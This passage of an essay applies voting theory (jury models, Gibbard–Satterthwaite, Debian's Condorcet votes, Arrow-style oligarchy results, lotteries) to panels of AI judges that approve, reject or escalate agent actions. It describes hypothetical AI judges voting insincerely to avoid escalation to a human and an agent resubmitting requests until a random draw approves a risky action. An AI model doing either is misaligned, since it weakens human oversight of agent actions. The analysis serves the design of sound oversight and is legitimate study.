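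Judge 2's false ballot is an example. It changes the shortlist from one whose worst option is deleting to one whose only option is keeping, which helps Judge 2 if Judge 2 is a pessimist. An AI judge instructed to prevent the worst outcome would be a pessimist in this sense, and overseers are quite likely to get such instructions.

The omninomination rule avoids the problem because it lists every voter's first choice. An optimist who votes honestly already has their favourite on the list, so they have nothing to gain by lying. A pessimist cannot remove the options that other voters rank first, and replacing their own favourite with something else cannot improve the worst option on the list.

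But if the shortlist includes every judge's first choice, it contains a single option only when the judges all agree on their first choice. A panel that escalates every longer shortlist would therefore decide a case itself only when it is unanimous. A rule that treats voters alike, lets any option win and protects against both optimists and pessimists can choose a single option only if the voters already agree on it, which is the closest that voting theory comes to the Wikipedia paragraph's claim. The drawback of escalating these cases is that any one judge can send a case to a human by ranking a different option first.

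### Juries that can hang

The voters discussed so far want different things. Judges on an oversight panel may instead all want to block unsafe actions and allow safe ones, but disagree only because they have noticed different evidence. Economists study this situation with models of juries.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 model, each juror has one private piece of evidence, which correctly indicates guilt or innocence with probability *p*. A juror wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above some threshold *q*. The jurors vote once, in secret and without discussion. If there are too few votes to convict, the jury acquits, so it cannot hang.

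A unanimity requirement would protect the innocent if every juror voted honestly. With 12 jurors and *p* = 0.8, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant would be 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. But if the other 11 are voting honestly, a juror who wants the right verdict should vote to convict even after seeing evidence of innocence. A vote to acquit changes the outcome only if the other 11 all vote to convict, and in that case there are 11 pieces of evidence for guilt and only this juror's against. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, the odds of guilt are then about a million to one.

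Every juror can reason this way, so honest voting is not an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of votes in which nobody would gain by changing their own. In the equilibrium that replaces it, jurors with evidence of innocence sometimes vote to convict. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, a reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, first appeared as a chapter of a thesis, *Public Institutions and Private Incentives* (Coughlan, 1999). The chapter reproduces their error rates for 12 jurors with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.9:

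| Votes needed to convict | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of convicting the innocent | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Chance of acquitting the guilty | 1.9% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 24.5% | 42.0% | 65.4% |

Unanimity convicts more innocent people than a requirement of eight votes, and it also acquits about ten times as many guilty ones.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that in laboratory juries of three or six people, many subjects under the unanimity rule voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence.

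Real juries, however, usually have a third outcome. According to *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (2026), 49 US states require juries in serious criminal cases to be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. Otherwise the jury hangs and the judge declares a mistrial. Coughlan (2000) adds mistrials to the model and finds that jurors can again vote honestly.

This is because a vote now matters in two situations, when all the other jurors vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit. A juror with evidence of innocence should think the second is more likely. In that case, an honest vote completes the acquittal, while a vote to convict would cause a mistrial.

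The thesis gives an exact condition for the case where a mistrial leads to a free retrial before a new jury. If *r* is the probability of guilt before the trial, honest voting is an equilibrium when every juror's threshold satisfies

(*r* / (1 − *r*)) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*) ≤ *q* / (1 − *q*) ≤ (*r* / (1 − *r*)) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In other words, each juror deciding alone would convict on evidence of guilt and acquit on evidence of innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example fails this condition. In it, guilt and innocence start out equally likely, so one piece of evidence raises the probability of guilt only to 80%, and the jurors need 90% to convict. Coughlan thinks a higher starting probability of guilt is more realistic because US federal juries convict in more than 80% of cases. If that probability is 80% (*r* = 0.8), any conviction threshold between 50% and 94% meets the condition.

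Honest voting can also persist in the original example if a mistrial carries a fixed loss instead of leading to a retrial. Coughlan calculates that the losses for a guilty defendant and an innocent one must then be within a factor of about four of each other.

An oversight panel would usually start with a much lower probability that an action is unsafe, since most of an agent's actions are harmless. Suppose 2% of actions are unsafe and each judge is right 80% of the time. If a judge sees evidence of danger, the probability that the action is unsafe rises to only about 7.5%. A judge that blocks actions only above 10% would vote to allow the action despite that evidence, so the condition fails and honest voting is no longer guaranteed.

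When honest voting does hold and mistrials always lead to retrials, Coughlan proves that both kinds of error become rarer as the number of votes needed for a verdict rises. Here is what that means for five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, if a new panel takes every case that ends without a verdict:

| Votes needed for a verdict | Null rate of each panel | Final verdicts that are wrong | Average number of panels per case |
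|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0% | 5.8% | 1.0 |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.9% | 1.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.1% | 3.0 |

This is an impressive reduction in errors, but it depends on free retrials and on each new panel making its own independent mistakes.

### Whether the same models count as a new jury

Running the same AI models again generally does not provide an independent second judgment. Models that always give the same answer to the same input will split the same way again. If their answers vary from run to run, some votes may change, but the models still have the same training and blind spots.

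Retrying can then make a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose a misleading label in the database causes each of five judges to answer wrongly 70% of the time. A single majority vote would be wrong about 84% of the time. If the developer reruns the panel until all five judges agree, the final verdict is wrong 98.6% of the time, because the judges are much more likely to all agree on the wrong answer than on the right one.

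A human, or a set of models with different training, would be closer to a new jury. But *A theory of hung juries and informative voting* (Kojima and Takagi, 2010) raises another difficulty in response to Coughlan. If later jurors know that an earlier jury hung, honest voting cannot be an equilibrium under any voting rule unless jurors are exactly as likely to get correct evidence about guilty defendants as about innocent ones. Coughlan's model assumes these accuracies are equal.

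AI judges are unlikely to meet this requirement, since tuning a judge to catch nearly every unsafe action usually causes more false alarms about safe ones. And a human who receives an escalated case normally knows that the panel split, because that is why the case was escalated. A developer could hide the split, but the human would then lose a useful clue about where to look.

Coughlan's thesis also describes a remedy that does not need a null outcome. The jurors take a non-binding straw vote, see the totals, and then cast their real votes. If their thresholds are close enough that they would all draw the same conclusion from the totals, they have no reason to lie in the straw vote. The error rates are then the same whether the final vote requires a majority or unanimity. This works even in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's original example, because all the jurors in it have the same threshold.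 AI judges can easily share evidence, so this may be an easier fix than adding a null outcome.

This problem may not arise with AI judges, though. The jurors in these models vote strategically because they think about when their votes will matter. An AI judge that is given one action to assess, and is not told that other judges exist, has no reason to vote strategically.

### Disagreement as a sign of unclear rules

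A null outcome might also be useful because people can learn from it. *Why Do Juries Hang*, on research by the National Center for State Courts, reports that weak evidence was the most common perceived cause of hung juries and that the length of the trial did not seem to matter. Members of hung juries also disagreed much more about the strength of the prosecution's case than members of juries that reached a verdict. A hung jury is therefore some evidence that the case itself was weak or close.

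But a split can also make the majority more believable. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) argues that near-unanimous votes to convict may reflect herding, in which jurors follow each other instead of the evidence. A dissenting vote suggests that the jurors thought for themselves, which can make the other votes more informative. If that is right, a developer should sometimes trust a 4–1 vote more than a 5–0 vote. AI judges that vote separately cannot copy each other, but similar training could still make them agree for reasons other than the evidence.

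The most detailed evidence about AI models comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. A model specification, or "spec", is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave. Zhang and colleagues used disagreement among models to look for places where a spec contradicts itself or leaves too much open.

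The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, an AI model wrote a user request that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions that leaned towards one or the other. In one request, a user wanted a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete requests, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

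Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. They counted a standard deviation of at least 1.5 as high, a level reached only if at least two models are 3 or more points apart. In a subset of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

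The researchers then tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in OpenAI's spec, the only detailed one that they found publicly available. Three AI models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios from each group:

| Scenarios | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
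| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues grouped scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share in which all five failed to comply with the spec rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end (last column). If a spec is clear, five very different answers should make it more likely that at least one complies. The rise therefore suggests that in some of these cases no answer could satisfy the spec.

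Some of the faults were direct contradictions. Under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid helping with harm. When a request might come from either a researcher or a criminal, the model can therefore break one rule by answering and another by refusing. Other faults were matters of interpretation. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer omitted both topics. One AI evaluator accepted this because the answer contained nothing false, but another marked the omission as a violation of the spec's requirement to be factual. Clarifying the requirement might settle this disagreement in a way that more votes would not.

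This supports treating a split as a reason to examine the rules, but many splits would not reveal a fault of this kind. Even in the scenarios with the most disagreement, at least one of the five models complied with the spec about 90% of the time. In some of those scenarios, the spec was still too vague to separate better answers from worse ones. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models complied with the spec by refusing, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The scenarios were designed to create conflicts, so these percentages do not show how often splits reveal faults in ordinary use.

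Agreement can also hide faults. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues considered this a violation of the spec's rule that no topic is off limits. A panel that escalated only disagreements would have missed it.

The researchers learned all of this by comparing the answers of twelve models, none of which had to abstain. A developer could do the same with an oversight panel by letting it decide every case, recording the 3–2 votes and using them to revise the rules later. Stopping to escalate is worthwhile only if a person needs to look at the case before the action goes ahead.

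## The case that the theorem gives a null outcome no special standing

Condorcet's method without a forced winner stops a voter from swapping one winner for another, but it offers no protection when voters care whether there is a winner. If a panel returns no verdict on deleting a database, the database keeps running, or the agent waits while a person looks into it. Judges can like or dislike that result as much as they would archiving the database. If they do, the null outcome is another alternative, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the set of alternatives that includes it.

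### The null as one more outcome

Suppose the three judges choose among deleting, archiving and keeping the database, and the panel returns no result unless one option is a Condorcet winner. The vote then has four possible outcomes, including "no result", and each judge has some ranking of all four. The rule is resolute because every set of rankings leads to exactly one outcome. It also has no dictator, so by the theorem some judge can sometimes gain by lying. This holds even if the ballot omits "no result", because Gibbard's broader result about game forms covers any procedure whose outcome depends on what people do.

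Two small cases show how it happens. In both, Judge 2 ranks archive, keep, delete and Judge 3 ranks keep, delete, archive.

| | Judge 1's true ranking | Result if honest | Judge 1's false ballot | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | delete, archive, keep, no result | no result | archive, delete, keep | archive |
| Case 2 | delete, no result, keep, archive | keep | delete, archive, keep | no result |

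In case 1, the honest ballots form a cycle, so no option wins, which is the outcome Judge 1 likes least. If Judge 1 ranks archiving first, archiving beats both other options 2–1, and Judge 1 gets their second choice instead of their last.

In case 2, Judge 1 most wants to delete the database and would rather the panel reach no decision than keep it. On honest ballots, keeping beats deleting with the votes of Judges 2 and 3 and archiving with the votes of Judges 1 and 3, so it wins. Judge 1 then swaps keeping and archiving, the bottom two options on their ballot. Archiving now beats keeping, the majorities form a cycle, and the panel returns no winner, which Judge 1 prefers to keeping the database.

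No single instruction a developer could give every judge about how to regard a null outcome would remove the incentive to lie in both cases. Judge 1 must like the null either less or more than the second-best option. If less, the lie in case 1 helps Judge 1, and if more, the lie in case 2 does.

Condorcet's method is fully strategy-proof when an odd number of voters cast ballots that always produce a Condorcet winner, but the null never occurs in that setting. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) describes a result by Campbell and Kelly that, among rules that let every option win, Condorcet's method is the only one that is strategy-proof there without being a dictatorship. Judge 1's lies work because they change whether a Condorcet winner exists, which no ballot can do in that setting. The false ballot creates a Condorcet winner in case 1 and destroys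 one in case 2.

Debian's Technical Committee shows that real voters do have opinions about null outcomes as such. On 5 February 2014, during a first vote on init systems, Langasek (2014), in *Bug#727708*, moved "further discussion", the default, to the top of a ten-line ballot to "allow a bit more time for drafting something we can all agree on". Another member, Colin Watson, also changed votes, and Ian Jackson announced that the default was now certain to win because four members had ranked it first. No proposal could get more than a 4–4 tie with the default, and a tie is not enough to beat it. These members had no need to lie about their preferences, because they wanted the null outcome, at least for a few days, and had the votes to get it.

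How much people want a null outcome depends on what they think will follow. Hertzog (2006), in *About the "condorcet" votes*, criticised a ballot that ranked the default, "Further discussion", directly after the voter's first choice. Hertzog took this to mean "My option or none" and argued that the only good reason to rank a proposal below the default was that it would hurt Debian. One commenter replied that the default meant doing nothing, which anyone who disagreed with a proposal would surely prefer. Another said that it meant trying again to find agreement. The voter thanked Hertzog for the explanation and planned to vote again because of an argument about the default rather than the proposals.

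### Ranking a rival below the default

Debian's counting procedure lets voters use this kind of preference strategically, which its designers may not have wanted. Step 2 drops any proposal that does not beat the default, and the chair breaks ties only in step 6. A group can therefore eliminate a rival proposal before the tie-break by ranking it below the default, even if the group actually prefers the rival to no decision.

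Take eight voters who split 4–4 between proposals A and B, and suppose all eight would rather have either proposal than the default. The result depends on how the two sides fill in the rest of their ballots:

| | B's supporters rank A second | B's supporters rank A below the default |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters rank B second** | tie, and the chair chooses | B wins |
| **A's supporters rank B below the default** | A wins | the default wins |

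In the bottom-left case, A beats the default 8 to 0, but B only ties the default 4–4 and is eliminated. A February 2014 message on Debian's mailing list gives this example and calls A's win "arguably a result of manipulation".

If the chair supports A, A wins an honest vote, so B's supporters have the most to gain from the trick. But each side wants to be the only one that tries it. If both do, all eight voters get their last choice, and the published tally shows half the committee rejecting each proposal, though nobody did.

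The real vote that month came close to this. Debian's *Bug#727708* (2014) records the eight ballots in the second vote on init systems, where sysvinit was the existing system and openrc a less popular alternative:

| Members | Ballot |
|---|---|
| Garbee, Allbery, Packard, Armstrong | systemd, upstart, openrc, sysvinit, further discussion |
| Watson | upstart, systemd, openrc, further discussion, sysvinit |
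| Barth | upstart, further discussion, systemd, openrc, sysvinit |
| Langasek | further discussion, upstart, systemd, openrc, sysvinit |
| Jackson | further discussion, sysvinit, openrc, upstart, systemd |

Systemd had beaten the default option, "further discussion", by only 5 to 3 before the chair broke the 4–4 tie between systemd and upstart. If Watson alone had moved systemd below "further discussion", those two options would have tied 4–4, systemd would have been eliminated, and upstart would have won without the chair's tie-breaking vote.

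Upstart led the default 6–2, so removing it in the same way would have taken two of systemd's supporters. If they and Watson had all done this, each moving only the rival system, both leading options would have dropped out and openrc would have won, even though seven of the eight members ranked it below both of them.

In a message to the project about this weakness, Thue proposed checking only the final winner against the default. If all of upstart's supporters ranked systemd below the default, the chair would still pick systemd from the tie, systemd would fail the check, and "further discussion" would win. Upstart's supporters would then have no reason to try the trick unless they really preferred further discussion to systemd. However, this only works if the chair does not think ahead. A chair who preferred upstart to further discussion could see that systemd would fail the check, and would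 choose upstart.

It is also hard to tell from a ballot whether someone has used the trick. In the committee's second tie, over whether software may require a specific init system, the chair had ranked the losing option, L, below "further discussion". Langasek was disappointed that the chair had given no explanation. Bdale Garbee (2014), in *Bug#727708*, replied that the ranking had made no difference to the result, and that the committee should not try to legislate on the matter in advance. His second point is a good reason to prefer no decision to L, but a strategic voter could have cast the same ballot.

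A high threshold makes the trick easier. Voss's *Quorum in the Debian Voting System* gives an example with 25 voters in which a proposal needs 20 votes over the default. Fifteen voters rank B first, A second and the default last, while ten rank A first, the default second and B last. B is the Condorcet winner, but only 15 voters prefer it to the default, so it is eliminated and A wins, which Voss considers a defect.

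An AI panel with a cautious threshold would have the same problem. Suppose five judges choose between archiving a database and keeping it, and an option needs four votes over "neither" to stay in contention. Three judges rank archiving first, keeping second and "neither" last. The other two rank keeping first, "neither" second and archiving last. Archiving gets only three votes over "neither" and is eliminated, while keeping gets all five and wins. The developer raised the threshold to prevent rash decisions, but it also lets two judges overrule three.

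Sending every tie to a null outcome does not prevent tactical voting either. In September 2021, when some developers wanted a tied committee vote to end in further discussion, a participant on Debian's mailing list warned of "a significant incentive for tactical voting". In the participant's example, four members support A, three support B and the eighth would rather have more discussion than either. Seven of the eight want a decision, but the eighth can turn A's 4–3 lead into a 4–4 tie by ranking B above A, whatever they think of the two. An AI panel that escalates ties would have the same problem, since a judge could vote for the weaker side to get human review.

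Not voting can have a similar effect if the rule requires a minimum turnout. In another of Voss's examples, 19 people vote for A over B, and the result counts only if at least 20 people vote. A 20th voter who prefers B would complete the quorum and make A win, so that person does better by not voting.

### When a null rule is strategy-proof

A rule with a null outcome can still be safe from manipulation. The theorem applies only to rules with at least three possible outcomes. If a panel can only approve an action or not approve it, and approval takes four votes out of five, a judge that wants approval can never gain by voting against it. This rule is safe because it has only two outcomes, whether the developer calls the second one a null outcome or "block". If the panel can approve, reject or escalate, the rule has three outcomes, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

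With three or more outcomes, a rule can still be strategy-proof if the judges' preferences are restricted. Suppose every judge prefers its favourite option to a null outcome, and a null outcome to every other option. Then a rule that chooses an option only if every judge ranks it first, and otherwise returns the null outcome, is strategy-proof. When the judges all agree, each gets its favourite and has no reason to lie. When they disagree, a single judge can change the result only by joining the others if they already agree on a different option, and it prefers the null outcome to that option.

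The protection disappears if one judge would accept a compromise. Suppose four judges rank archiving first, and the fifth ranks deleting first, archiving second and the null outcome third. Honest voting produces the null outcome, but the fifth judge can get archiving instead by reporting it as its first choice.

Unanimity is also the strictest standard, so this rule deadlocks more often than any with a lower threshold. Five judges choosing among three options can combine their first choices in 243 ways, and only three of those are unanimous. Unanimity is not necessary if all judges prefer no winner to any compromise, because a rule that requires only three or four of the five first choices is then strategy-proof too. A judge that votes insincerely can only take its vote from its first choice and give it to an option it likes less than no winner. Most of the protection therefore comes from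 the judges' refusal to compromise, and a developer probably would not want a panel of such judges.

In a more useful pattern, escalation is the middle option between approval and rejection. Judges whose first choice is to approve or reject rank escalation second, and judges whose first choice is to escalate can rank the other two in either order. This is the single-scale pattern to which the theorem does not apply, with the outcomes on a line from approve through escalate to reject. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

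Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed how to build strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences. Each of *n* judges names only a favourite outcome. The rule adds *n* − 1 fixed ballots, orders all 2*n* − 1 along the line, and selects the middle one. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved that Moulin's results hold for any set of at least two points on a line, so they cover a panel with three outcomes.

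Here is how this works for a panel of five that approves if four judges vote to approve, rejects if four vote to reject and otherwise escalates. The four fixed ballots are one approve, two escalate and one reject. That makes nine ballots, and the fifth in order decides:

| Judges' votes (approve–escalate–reject) | With the fixed ballots | Fifth ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0–1 | 5–2–2 | approve |
| 3–0–2 | 4–2–3 | escalate |
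| 2–1–2 | 3–3–3 | escalate |
| 1–0–4 | 2–2–5 | reject |

The fifth ballot is "approve" only if at least five of the nine ballots are. One of those is fixed, so four judges must vote "approve". The same goes for "reject". In general, if a verdict needs *k* of *n* judges, the fixed ballots are *n* − *k* for approve, *n* − *k* for reject and 2*k* − *n* − 1 for escalate. The last number cannot be negative, so *k* must be more than half of *n*.

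No judge gains by lying. Suppose a judge prefers to approve. If the panel escalates, changing this judge's vote can only take support away from approval, and might tip the panel into rejecting, which the judge ranks below escalating. If the panel rejects, the other four judges have all voted to reject, so the fifth vote cannot matter. The same reasoning applies to a judge that prefers to reject, with approval and rejection swapped. A judge that prefers to escalate is overruled only when the other four agree, and then its vote cannot change the result either.

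A developer who worries more about harmful actions than about delays could require all five judges' votes to approve an action but only three to reject it, by using two fixed ballots for escalate and two for reject. For judges with single-peaked preferences, every strategy-proof rule that treats them alike, and never picks an outcome when they all prefer another, comes from some choice of fixed ballots. With five judges and three outcomes there are only 15 such choices, so a developer could list them all.

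The assumption excludes judges that like escalation least. Suppose a server is failing and a person would take an hour to respond. A judge might want to approve a risky repair but think that even a firm rejection, which lets the agent try something else, is better than an hour's wait. If three other judges vote to reject and one votes to approve, an honest vote from this judge leads to escalation. By voting to reject, it brings the total to four and gets the rejection it prefers. A developer who penalises judges for every case that reaches a human could easily produce judges like this by accident. (Whether AI judges would act on such preferences is a separate question.)

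The rule also works for only one proposal at a time. If the panel chooses among keeping, archiving and deleting a database, escalation must be placed on the same line as those options. Suppose the order is keep, archive, escalate, delete. Judges that most want to keep the database must then prefer archiving it to asking a human, but many sensible judges would not.

Moulin's result does not require the middle option to be a null outcome. If the choices were to approve the deletion, approve it after making a backup, or reject it, the same nine ballots would protect the vote from manipulation in the same way, and the panel would always return a decision. Escalation is safe from manipulation here only because it lies between the other two outcomes in every judge's ranking.

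### Vetoes in place of a dictator

Theorists working on Arrow's theorem, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite both used in their original proofs, have directly studied what happens when a group may leave a question undecided. The theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The rule must accept any rankings, must place one option above another when everyone does, and must compare two options using only how individuals compare those two. The group ranking must also be complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that if it places *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it places *x* above *z*. Arrow proved that any rule that meets all these conditions is a dictatorship.

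One obvious response to Arrow's theorem is to weaken its conditions. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014, dating from 1969) examines Frederic Schick's proposal to let the group's ties be intransitive, so that it could be indifferent between *x* and *y* and between *y* and *z* but still prefer *x* to *z*. Gibbard found the result as embarrassing as Arrow's. Every rule that meets the other conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy", named after the veto that let a single deputy in the old Polish parliament stop a measure. Under such a rule, a particular set of individuals decides every question on which they all agree, and the group is indifferent whenever they disagree.

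Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept full transitivity and dropped completeness instead, so the group may leave two options unranked. This is closer to a null outcome, but the result is again an oligarchy. If two of its members disagree about a pair of options, the group leaves that pair unranked.

The three judges' cycle shows the main step of Weymark's proof. Judge 1 ranks delete, archive, keep, while Judges 2 and 3 both rank keeping above deleting. Suppose Judges 1 and 2 can settle any comparison when they agree, and no smaller group can. Both rank archiving above keeping, so the panel does too. If the panel also sided with Judge 1 against Judge 2 and ranked deleting above archiving, then by transitivity it would have to rank deleting above keeping. Only Judge 1 ranks them that way, so Judge 1 would have settled a comparison against both colleagues. Under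 Arrow's conditions, anyone who can do that once can settle every comparison, which contradicts the assumption that no group smaller than the pair can. The panel therefore cannot side with Judge 1, so Judge 2 has a veto, and by the same reasoning so does Judge 1.

If the rule must also treat all judges alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone. The panel then ranks one option above another only if no judge has the opposite preference, so a single dissent leaves the pair unranked. A panel with a dictator, by contrast, can rank nearly everything. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and making the ranking as complete as possible.

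Weymark also compares the two oligarchies and finds that both leave the same set of unbeaten options if no individual is indifferent between any two options. The human who receives the case therefore has the same list to choose from, whether the panel reports that two options are tied or that it has no verdict on them.

The same thing happens when a panel answers connected questions of fact. Suppose the judges think that deleting a database is safe only if it is unused and has a backup:

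| | Unused | Backed up | Unused and backed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (Dietrich and List, 2006) concludes that the common suggestion of letting the panel leave some questions open "does not lead very far". The paper requires the panel to use the same method for every question, to adopt any set of answers on which all the judges agree, and to accept whatever follows logically from what it has accepted. For connected questions like these, only oligarchies meet those requirements. Again, treating the judges equally leaves only the unanimity rule, and requiring an answer to every question leaves only a dictatorship. Letting individual judges leave questions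 open as well does not allow any other rules.

Suppose a panel of five judges needs four votes to accept a statement. Judges 1 to 4 say that a database is unused, and Judges 1, 2, 3 and 5 say that it has a backup. The panel accepts both statements, so it must also accept that the database is unused and backed up, which only Judges 1, 2 and 3 believe. If the same method applies to every question, three votes must therefore be enough. Repeating the argument with other overlapping groups reduces the number to two, then one, then none, which is absurd. Only requiring all five votes avoids this, because the same five judges then support every accepted statement.

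The theorem doesn't apply to real panels with a four-vote rule because they give up the logical step. In the example, the panel would state that the database is unused and that it has a backup, but return no verdict on whether both are true. These results are consistent, but a person who received the escalated case might wonder what was left to decide.

*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) applies the same mathematics to vague language. Supervaluationism is the view that a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable interpretation of its words, false only if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The paper shows that, for a sufficiently rich set of statements, this is the only rule that meets five conditions. The rule must accept any consistent interpretations, follow them when they all agree completely, accept the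 logical consequences of what it accepts, judge each statement separately, and let every interpretation make a difference at least sometimes. The last condition is weaker than equal treatment, so a developer who gives some judges on a panel more influence than others still ends up with a unanimity rule, unless some judges have no influence at all.

This is perhaps the best support in this literature for a null as an honest description of disagreement, but describing a disagreement is different from deciding a case. List and colleagues give the example of a nineteenth-century New York case about whether whale oil was fish oil. It was on the ordinary meaning of "fish" at the time, but not on the scientific meaning, so a supervaluationist who accepts both meanings would say that the statement "whale oil is fish oil" was neither true nor false. But an inspector was asking for a $75 fee for inspecting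 three casks of the oil. The court had to decide whether the defendant, a fisherman, owed the fee, and it ruled for the inspector.

The more promising way out is to stop judging each statement separately. List and colleagues describe rules that take a majority vote on the basic questions and derive the rest by logic. The three judges would find that the database is unused and backed up, so deleting it is safe, even though only Judge 1 believes deletion is safe. Some may find this hard to accept, but the panel always reaches a consistent answer without a null outcome.

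These oligarchy results do not apply to a panel that votes on a single action with no connected questions, so such a panel can require four votes out of five. They matter more for a set of reward models that rank three or more responses. If the combined ranking must be transitive, must compare each pair using only how the models rank that pair, and must weight every model equally, it can include only the comparisons on which no model disagrees.

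## The case for always returning a result, and what a null does in reward-model training

If a set of reward models can rank one response above another only when none of them disagrees, many pairs stay unranked and the developer has less to train on. An obvious reply is that a decision procedure should always produce a decision. Kurt Roeckx, Debian's project secretary, took this view on the project's bug tracker in February 2014, during the dispute over init systems. Roeckx thought a vote "should always result in something", even if the chair had ranked the tied options equally and so had no preference that could break the tie.

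Antti-Juhani Kaijanaho, who replied on Debian's tracker, had been in that position. Kaijanaho often cast a blank vote when chairing an association's meetings in Finland. This produced a tie once, and law, custom and the association's constitution obliged Kaijanaho to choose. Langasek disagreed with Roeckx about giving the chair a separate choice, arguing that a casting vote that differs from the chair's own ballot can only be strategic, and that a chair with a preference should put it on the ballot. None of them suggested leaving the tie unresolved.

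That was sensible for init systems because Debian could have released a working system with either leading candidate. It is harder to accept when one of the tied options is deleting a database. A casting vote also gives one voter more power than the others, which is one reason to consider a lottery instead.

### Settling a cycle by lottery

A random dictatorship picks one ballot at random and follows it. In 1977 Gibbard proved that random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof randomized voting rules that never select an option when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, point out that these rules have a large variance and miss good compromises.

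Suppose five judges must decide whether to delete, archive or keep a database. Two rank the options delete, archive, keep; two rank them keep, archive, delete; and one ranks them archive, keep, delete. Archiving beats each of the other options 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner. Random dictatorship, which follows one judge chosen at random, archives the database 20% of the time and deletes it 40% of the time. If the judges are instead voting on a single action and only one reckless judge would approve it, the action has a 20% chance of approval. If the agent can resubmit the request for a new draw each time, the chance of approval within five attempts is 67%.

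To reduce the variance, Brandt and Lederer offer a rule that gives each option a probability proportional to some power of its head-to-head wins, counting ties as half. Archiving has two wins here, keeping has one and deleting has none, so archiving gets 67% with the first power and 97% with the fifth. Like the lottery rule that Lederer discusses, this rule protects only weakly against lying.

Maximal lotteries use the size of each majority. The margin of *x* over *y* is the share of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the share who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery is maximal if, against any other lottery, an option drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero over an option drawn from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the winner's lead in the contest between the other two. For the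 earlier example with 23 voters, this gives:

| Option | Contest between the other two | Lead | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C, 13–10 | 3 | 27% |
| B | C beats A, 15–8 | 7 | 64% |
| C | A beats B, 12–11 | 1 | 9% |

The Borda count ranks C first, but C has the lowest probability here. The three judges' preferences about the database form a cycle with equal leads, so deleting, archiving and keeping each get a probability of one third.

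A maximal lottery settles every cycle without a null outcome and without an arbitrary choice of which majority to ignore. However, it is not fully strategy-proof, and neither is any other lottery rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. It also gives all the probability to an option that beats each of the others by only 51% to 49%.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training a language model. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a game between two versions of the model, where the payoff is the probability that people prefer one version's response to the other's. The developer looks for the version with the best worst-case result against any opponent, usually by training the model against its own earlier versions. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for changing the model, the solution is the maximal lottery.

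Worst-case performance is a good argument for Nash learning over a single score. Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and let η measure how sharply their choices respond to differences in benefit. A method's worst-case ratio is the most times greater the average benefit of the best possible policy could be than that of the policy the developer gets. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, this ratio is at most about η/2 for Nash learning and at least about η for Bradley–Terry reward learning without a penalty. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator can improve on η/2.

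The developer can no longer compute a score for each response separately. Adding a near-copy of an existing response can also change the lottery, however close the copy is, although exact copies do no harm.

Randomness is easy to accept in a chatbot because language models already sample their responses. Conitzer and colleagues also see a fairness argument for it, since any single answer to a controversial question will leave out something that matters to one side. They also mention rules that pick several answers, which the model could present as a list. Both ideas are less useful to an oversight panel. A one-in-three chance of deleting a database may be fair to the judges, but the database's owner would probably rather be asked first.

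### How a reward model averages a split out of sight

Most reward models settle disagreements by giving every response a score, rather than by lottery. Suppose an annotator prefers response *y* to response *y′*, and let *d* = *r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*) be the difference in their scores. The Bradley–Terry loss for that comparison is log(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is small when the preferred response scores much higher. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss.

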